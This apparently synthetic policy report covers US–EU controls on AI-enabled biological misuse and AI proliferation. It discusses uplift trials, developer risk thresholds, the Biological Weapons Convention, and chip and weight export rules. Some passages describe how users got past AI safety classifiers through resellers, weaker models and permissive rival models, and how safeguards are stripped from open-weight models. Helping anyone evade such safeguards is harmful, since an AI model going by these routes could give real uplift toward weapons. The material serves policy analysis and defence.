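# US and EU cooperation against AI-enabled biological misuse and the spread of advanced AI

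## Two risks, two jurisdictions and the rules they share

Biologists now routinely use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, design enzymes and plan experiments. The same abilities could help someone trying to make a pathogen or a toxin. Governments in the United States and the European Union restrict many of the things that person would need, including laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. They do this under separate laws, some of which predate the use of AI in biology. These laws overlap in some places, conflict in others and leave gaps.

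The restrictions are meant to address two risks, misuse and proliferation. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, whether or not any of them uses it. People often conflate the two in policy debates, even though a measure that helps against one may do nothing about the other.

### Misuse, proliferation and where they meet

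*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers who wanted to show the danger of misuse reversed the objective of a generative drug-discovery model, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours they had tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known agents and some new. If an employee of a drug company did the same in order to poison people, that would be misuse without proliferation, because the company already owned the model and the employee already had access to it.

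Proliferation can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a university group posts online a model that designs DNA sequences. Laboratories in dozens of countries gain that ability, and perhaps all of them use it to look for new antibiotics. Governments still worry, because they cannot know who will have a copy in five years. They also cannot simply ban the model, because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate civilian uses and military or harmful ones.

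Both risks depend on who has a model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets inside an AI model, and whoever has them can run it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can refuse a request, keep a log and close an account. If it publishes the weights instead, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it on private hardware and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. A model's ability to help with biology therefore matters more once its weights are public, because the few people who would misuse that help get it along with everyone else, and the developer cannot tell them apart.

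Evo 2 is a biological AI model, meaning one trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biological molecules. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but they then published the weights, so retraining the model required nobody's permission. As Chan and colleagues recount, other researchers retrained it on data from 110 such viruses, after which it showed a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. This ability falls far short of a weapon, and vaccine makers want it too.

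Open release is common among such tools. The same review cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools that the researchers classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open, though that percentage deserves little weight because it is based on so few tools. More tellingly, the researchers saw no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

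### From a file to a living thing

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, matter as well as biological ones. They learn mostly from text and can explain a protocol or help with a failed experiment. Biological models are of little use to people who cannot work in a laboratory, and a chatbot may help them do that work, though how much it helps is disputed. Developers also build agents, in which a general-purpose model plans a task and operates other software, including biological models, so the distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear.

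Every model outputs only information. DNA carries instructions as a sequence of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A customer can send a file of these letters to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. The product is called synthetic DNA, and a cell reads it like any other DNA. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't need to order it from a company. Any check on the sequence must then be built into the machine or done by its seller.

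Scientists have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses in laboratory tests. According to the same review, no published study has done this with a new human pathogen. Viruses are nonetheless the obvious concern because, as the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes, their genomes are shorter and easier to synthesize than those of more complex organisms. Building a virus still requires equipment, trained people and successful experiments.

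A government can intervene at six points along this route, and the authority that would act differs from point to point.

| Point | What a government can do there | Who acts in the United States | Who acts in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Require a licence before advanced AI chips go abroad | Commerce Department | National licensing offices, under common EU law |
| Model weights | License exports; make developers guard weights against theft | Commerce Department for exports; Congress for a general security duty | National licensing offices for exports; the AI Office for security duties |
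| Access to a model | Test for dangerous abilities; require safeguards | CAISI for tests; Congress for binding safeguards | The AI Office, for general-purpose models |
| Laboratory goods | Require a licence before pathogens or equipment go abroad | Commerce Department | National licensing offices, under common EU law |
| DNA orders | Make sellers check the sequence and the customer | White House for buyers with federal funding; Congress for everyone | EU legislators for a common duty; otherwise member states |
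| Research funding | Attach conditions or withhold money | White House and funding agencies | The Commission for EU programmes; member states for their own |

Interest in these points extends beyond the West. Institutes in China, Russia, Europe and the United States endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The paper urges governments to set screening policies for makers of DNA and of desktop synthesizers, and to consider whether to limit open access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

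### Who decides what

The European Union can act only where its treaties give it the power. They give it power over trade, so a single regulation on dual-use exports, with one list of controlled items, applies directly in all 27 member states. National authorities, however, decide whether to grant each licence. A licence from one of them is valid throughout the EU's customs territory, so a lenient office in one country can weaken the control for all. The treaties also leave national security solely to each member state. The Commission can therefore propose changes to export law and maintain the common list, but it cannot order a government to refuse a particular sale. A member state may also control items that are not on the list if it has public security concerns.

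For AI, by contrast, the Commission's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, a joint briefing with RAND Europe and others, found that the act did not cover risk assessments by developers of biological tools. It also found that no EU law governed the screening of DNA orders at the time, so companies regulated themselves.

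In the United States, the federal government holds nearly all the relevant powers, but they are split among several parts of it. The Commerce Department writes the export rules for dual-use goods and can tighten them without a vote in Congress. It also issues the licences, with other departments reviewing applications. The White House sets policy on risky research, chiefly through conditions on federal funding, so a laboratory that takes no federal money can avoid much of it. Presidents can also reverse their predecessors' policies. The 2023 executive order on AI called for an evaluation of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological threats, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

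The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for national security risks. But according to the Belfer Center, the United States has no comprehensive federal regime that requires review before release or lets officials stop a deployment. Congress could create one, and unlike an executive order, a statute would bind private companies and outlast a president.

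American and European officials therefore seldom face a counterpart with the same powers. The Commerce Department can commit to refusing a class of export licences, but the Commission cannot, and in the Trade and Technology Council, which the two sides launched in 2021, it could not make commitments for 27 national licensing offices. The EU has more power over AI models, because the AI Office enforces a law and CAISI has none of its own to enforce.

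### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention binds both the United States and every EU member. It entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, whatever its origin, so it already applies to such agents when they are designed with AI. Article I does not mention use, but the parties reaffirmed in 1996 that use is also a violation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

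Three further articles matter for US and EU controls. Article III forbids a party to help anyone else acquire such weapons, which provides the treaty basis for export controls. Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prevent these weapons on its own territory. Because the treaty binds states, it reaches a lone extremist or a careless company only through this article, and each government decides what measures to take. Article X is in tension with these restrictions because it gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Importing countries cite it when an exporter refuses to supply them.

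The convention has no way to check that its parties comply. An international organization carries out the chemical weapons treaty. For biology, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025) describes only the unit itself, which the last review conference enlarged from three staff members to four. Parties exchange annual reports on their laboratories and related matters, and the record stood at 113 reports in September 2025, well short of the full membership. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request.

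Negotiators worked from the 1990s on a legally binding protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and US opposition continued for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the parties to focus less on the proposal's details and more on the political opening.

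It is unclear how wide that opening is. A working group that the parties set up in 2022 has been drafting measures to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 session. The American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and objected to letting bodies that are not states parties pay into a fund for international cooperation. The EU is one such body, since only its member states have joined the convention. The Dutch delegation replied that if the EU could not contribute, the Netherlands probably would not either. In the same week, the United States and Germany held a joint event on AI tools for implementing the convention, according to UNODA's programme.

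By the end of August the delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates progress, because the group works by consensus and all agreement is provisional until the whole text is settled. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs already agreed in informal talks. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The hardest matters also remain unresolved, including the limits on a state's right to refuse exports, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 will then consider what it has produced.

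Even if states agree on the draft in December, the convention would still have no inspectors. The draft would create a body to review developments in science and technology, which could consider AI, and a further working group to discuss verification. For some years, the shared ban will depend on what each government does at home under Article IV.

### Does it work if only one side has it?

A national control can be evaded if only one side of the Atlantic has it. Suppose that every DNA company in the United States checked its orders and no company in Europe did. A buyer whom an American company turned away could place the same order with a European one. American screening would still stop careless buyers and might leave a record of the attempt, but a patient adversary would get the DNA. The Centre for Future Generations warns more generally that uneven oversight lets risks through wherever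 the rules are weakest.

A funding condition depends less on the other side's cooperation. If the United States refuses to fund a dangerous experiment, the refusal applies to every laboratory that depends on American money, whatever the European Commission does, although a laboratory may find another sponsor. The effect of one side's rules on model weights is harder to judge. Weights published in one jurisdiction are in practice published in the other, so the more permissive side can undo the stricter side's work. But a developer that wants to sell in a large market may follow that market's safety rules everywhere, in which case one side's law protects both.

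A control that fails this test is a candidate for joint action, but not necessarily a good one. If a supplier in a third country can fill the same order, an agreement between the US and the EU may only lead the buyer to switch to that supplier.

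## How much AI adds to the danger of biological misuse

How far governments should restrict AI models depends partly on how much the models would help an attacker. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a textbook provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

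The argument that AI raises the risk of misuse has four premises:

1. AI models supply knowledge that is otherwise scarce.
2. This knowledge carries over to work in a laboratory.
3. People who intend harm would use it.
4. The barriers that already exist would not stop them.

The argument that AI adds to the danger of biological misuse depends on all of its claims being true, and researchers have tested those claims very unevenly. They have run experiments on how well people answer biological questions with AI and on what novices can do with it in a laboratory. There is much less public evidence about the intentions of people who use AI for risky biology, and the most detailed account comes from a company describing its own users.

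### Scarce knowledge

Early tests found little evidence that AI models would help an attacker much more than the internet already does. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Chan and colleagues, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour and suggested ways to acquire them, but this was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later ran a controlled experiment with 100 participants. Access to its GPT-4 model improved their accuracy at most mildly over internet access alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. At RAND, an American research organization, teams planned attacks with and without an AI model, and the researchers found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

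Later models have more knowledge of biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise. But a model's score does not measure how well a person would do with the model's help.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave novices problems from eight test sets and ample time to solve them, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with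 or without AI.

Novices with AI had an estimated 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds ratio makes the change look somewhat larger than it was, since accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, though the assisted novices got most of their answers wrong.

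The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. This comparison may overstate the novices' ability, because the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who could consult them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent and the novices 25 per cent. The novices evidently left much of the available help unused, so people who are better at working with AI might gain more.

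AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, AI's advantage on other tasks came partly from finding the right source, although the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the virology task's instructions. Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that AI supplies scarce knowledge, at least for problems that end in a written answer or code.

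### From advice to laboratory work

Someone who can answer questions about viruses may not be able to grow one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether AI helps novices with the physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

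The participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the programs developers use to detect and block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

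Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

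The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight. The model estimated that novices with AI were 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task without AI, about 14 would complete it with AI on this estimate, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI helped, but it also includes 2, so the trial does not rule out an effect that a government would care about. A very large effect, such as a quadrupling, is unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

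Other measures suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent kept cells growing, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further before failing might succeed with more time, though the trial could not test this.

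Many sceptics believe that hands-on skill is the real obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like under a microscope, but the user still has to recognize them. Some of the trial's results fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it showed them what to do, and the AI users' confidence in their models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

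But tacit knowledge was not the only barrier in this trial, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models. Assembling DNA, for example, required choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Most participants failed at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Yet more than half of those without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for novices because it relies on tacit knowledge.

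This matters because developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skill through a screen. The trial used models available between June and August 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice had become more accurate by 2026. In one example, a newer model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method, both of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis that found current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from commercially made DNA. In both cases the researchers judged the advice, but no novice had to carry it out. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the effect of the better advice on actual laboratory work is unknown.

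Newer models still have weaknesses that would matter to a novice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment, and scored each agent's choice against the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, usually could not supply such a hint. However, the test is small, each agent attempted each task only once, and a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one.

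Tests that use tidier data than labs normally produce may make models look more useful than they are. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The company says it created them because charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another system combined AI agents with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people did. For now, automation mostly helps people who already have access to a well-equipped laboratory, not the novices the trial studied.

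### How a developer rates its own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy with separate thresholds for known weapons and new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed this threshold.

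CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, says a model reaches this threshold when a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialized expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. In its July 2026 assessment, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

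It is becoming harder to judge whether models fall below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again placed the model below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model also assessed in June, Anthropic considered the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it acknowledged uncertainty.

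These ratings do not contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and a different question. They are also partly precautionary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The evidence for its current models is no longer certain, so the company has added stronger safeguards. A CB-1 rating therefore does not mean that anyone has observed a novice building a weapon with Claude's help.

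Anthropic is also assessing its own product, and outsiders can check only part of the work. MCNAIR points out that the company relies on tests that people have to run. The latest automated test for novel weapons that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. Tests with human participants can be more realistic, but they take longer to repeat for each new model.

### Models that design biology

Biological AI models raise a different concern from chatbots because they can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. People who already have training and a laboratory are the most likely to gain from them.

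The strongest demonstration of what such models can do is the 16 working bacteriophages that scientists made with Evo and Evo 2. The scientists based their designs on a small, well-known phage and found the results substantially novel. But a later study, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that Evo 2's workable genomes were evolutionarily close to known ones. Other researchers found that the model's sequences poorly reproduced features of natural genomes, including their long-range organization. Chan and colleagues add that a design can be dangerous without being very new.

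A virus that could cause a pandemic would be much harder to design than a phage, because it would need to replicate efficiently in people, spread between them and perhaps evade their immunity. A laboratory can test many phage designs on bacteria in a dish, but an attacker has no comparable way to test how a virus spreads through a population. Phage design still matters for policy because restrictions that apply only to the largest AI systems could miss it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively lightweight model can design new phages after further training on detailed biological data.

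RAND's Global Risk Index is meant to identify which biological tools deserve attention. The earlier figures on open release come from this survey of 1,107 tools. Nearly as many of these tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the preceding four years combined, so a list of risky tools would soon be out of date. Of the 57 advanced tools that the researchers examined in detail, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. The index compares the abilities that could assist misuse with how easily people can get the tool. This helps in deciding what to test first, but it cannot show how far a particular person would get with a tool, which also depends on their skill and laboratory.

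### Five cases of possible misuse

Trials cannot recruit people who intend harm, so it is harder to test whether such people would use AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It did not name the institutions or countries involved. To its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

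The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It described civilian researchers, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

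In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic estimated that these two models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

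In the third case, a customer of another reseller used a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application proposed studying how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable the immune system.

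The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were researchers studying new compounds with medical uses. One was looking for painkillers and other drugs, but some molecules in the collection act on targets linked to paralysis. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe certain agents vaguely in progress reports.

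Anthropic writes of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company said in its report that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, and it erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could do so much harm. The users' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because Anthropic does not serve their regions and a scientist with an innocent project would also have had to use a reseller or a disguised connection. The request for vague descriptions is harder to explain, but a confidential research programme might require them.

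The company argues that a lack of stated intent proves little, because a sophisticated programme would hide its purpose even from its own staff. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a fair reason to investigate such cases, but it also means that the same conversation can fit either a vaccine project or a weapons project, and reading more of it may not show which it is.

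The five cases are also not a representative sample, because Anthropic chose them from the most notable activity it had found. When it searched 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, a policy that would also apply to its own products. The cases show that scientists connected to state institutions want American models enough to evade controls, but they are not evidence that a novice is planning an attack.

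### Safeguards, materials and the number of attackers

A developer's safeguards are the first barrier an attacker would meet. In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based tasks, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But the study used 2025 models, and Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards. The bird flu case suggests that classifiers can at least push a user towards a weaker model. They work less well when another company offers a capable model with fewer restrictions, as the chikungunya case shows, and they do not work at all on an open-weight model if the person running it removes them.

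Obtaining materials is a further obstacle, which the laboratory trial did not test because Hong and colleagues gave participants equipment, cells and DNA. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention and then complete the whole process, whereas the participants did the tasks separately. Sceptics can therefore reasonably say that a novice's real chance of success is lower than the trial's 5 to 7 per cent. However, commercial suppliers sell much of what a laboratory needs, and some check DNA orders less carefully than others. People who already work in a suitable laboratory need suppliers less, and Chan and colleagues single out these insiders because they can bypass the checks that stop others.

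Sceptics also point out that few people both want to cause mass death and are able to organize a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and scientifically trained members, yet its earlier attempts to kill with biological agents failed. If capable attackers are this rare, even a substantial uplift may change little. For example, multiplying a one-in-a-thousand chance of success by 1.4 would raise it to only 1.4 in a thousand.

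One good reply is that a small probability can still justify precautions if the harm is large enough, and a transmissible pathogen could kill people far beyond where it was released. Another is that AI may increase the number of people who try. A trial that assigns everyone the same tasks can measure how much AI improves their performance, but not how many people would attempt the work only because they had AI. No public data show how many such people there are. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first. He sees this as a reason to build preventive measures now.

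The size of the uplift also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. A lone attacker would gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organized group could combine that help with its members' skills and equipment. States may gain the least in relative terms, since they can already employ experts. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to a state programme, because it has the staff, proprietary data and laboratories to use it.

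## Controls on AI chips and model weights

Governments can try to limit who gets a capable AI model by controlling the chips that developers need to train one, or the weights that training produces. Their main legal tool is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Export controls work better on chips than on weights because a chip has to leave a factory and cross a border, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them like any other file.

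### How AI capability spreads

An actor can get a capable AI model in four ways. It can buy or smuggle chips and train its own model, steal someone else's model weights, download published weights, or train a model on another model's outputs.

Governments can control chip purchases directly by requiring licences. Training a leading general-purpose model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can design or manufacture them. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so the seller of a chip made in Taiwan may need a US licence even if the chip never enters the United States. Smuggling is harder to stop. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, report growing evidence that Chinese firms obtain advanced chips through third countries. They add that broader controls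 are harder to enforce and increase the incentive to evade them.

Export licensing does not prevent the theft of model weights. Protection against theft depends on the owner's security, so the relevant law is a duty to secure the weights. The EU AI Act imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the United States has no general federal equivalent. Export licensing also does not cover published weights, because American and European export laws both exempt information that is already public.

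The remaining route is distillation, in which a company sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Only text crosses the border, and the questions may look like ordinary use to the strong model's developer. The developer can look for bulk querying and check who its customers are, but determined users find ways around these checks, as the reseller in the chikungunya case did.

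Distillation may spread dangerous biological knowledge less efficiently than it spreads general ability. The new model learns from the original model's answers, so it cannot learn from those that the original developer's safeguards block. But it may still become better at reasoning and troubleshooting, and its maker can add biological data from elsewhere.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule to control both AI chips and model weights worldwide. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

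| Tier | EU members | Advanced AI chips | Weights of controlled closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close partners | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden | No licence for companies from these countries, if they certified how they would use the chips | No licence for companies from these countries |
| Most other countries | The other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Licence, with approval likely until the country reached its cap | Licence, with refusal likely |
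| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | None | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely |

The cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000, so the cap allowed roughly 49,000 of them. A country could get up to twice as many if its government gave security assurances to the United States. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year, needed no licence.

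The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, more than almost any developer had used by then. This threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. In effect, the rule covered only closed models that were more advanced than open ones.

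The rule also covered weights that developers produced abroad on American chips. For example, a French company that had trained a sufficiently large closed model in France on Nvidia hardware would have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to give the weights to a Polish company, and the department would have started from a presumption of refusal. Similarly, under the chip provisions, a German data centre that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish company, or rent them to one for training a controlled model, unless the department agreed.

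To prevent theft, the rule required companies that stored controlled weights abroad to keep them on dedicated devices, vet staff and limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for submitting questions. For a model that fills two terabytes, any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second would be fast enough. These duties protected against theft more directly than the licence requirement did, but they did not apply to every developer in the United States.

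European officials objected on the day the administration announced the rule. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the tiers divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the limits would disrupt plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

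The single-market objection is strong. Goods and services move freely between EU members, so different US licensing rules for Germany and Poland would have obstructed trade that European law protects. Calcara and Meyers point out that the countries facing stricter rules included some of Washington's firmest supporters on security. But free movement also explains part of the American concern, because chips could leave the EU through whichever member state enforced its export controls worst. The rule was supposed to reflect how well each country could prevent smuggling, but treating members separately could not solve a problem that arose from their shared market.

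The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It acted mainly for domestic reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. But the Commerce Department did not delete the rule from its regulations, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

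### American rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department formally removed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. This ended both the tiers that split the EU and the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US export law therefore no longer specifically controls the weights of general-purpose models. It still forbids people from knowingly assisting a foreign biological weapons programme, but an exporter with no reason to suspect such a purpose can send closed weights to most of the world without a licence.

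Chips remain under export control. Before November, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to supply them anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies in those five countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

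Policy on direct sales to China has moved the other way. Until January 2026 the department presumed that it would refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200, a chip close to the most advanced. Since then it has considered applications case by case, under conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and must already be on sale in the United States.
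- Exports must not delay American orders, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.
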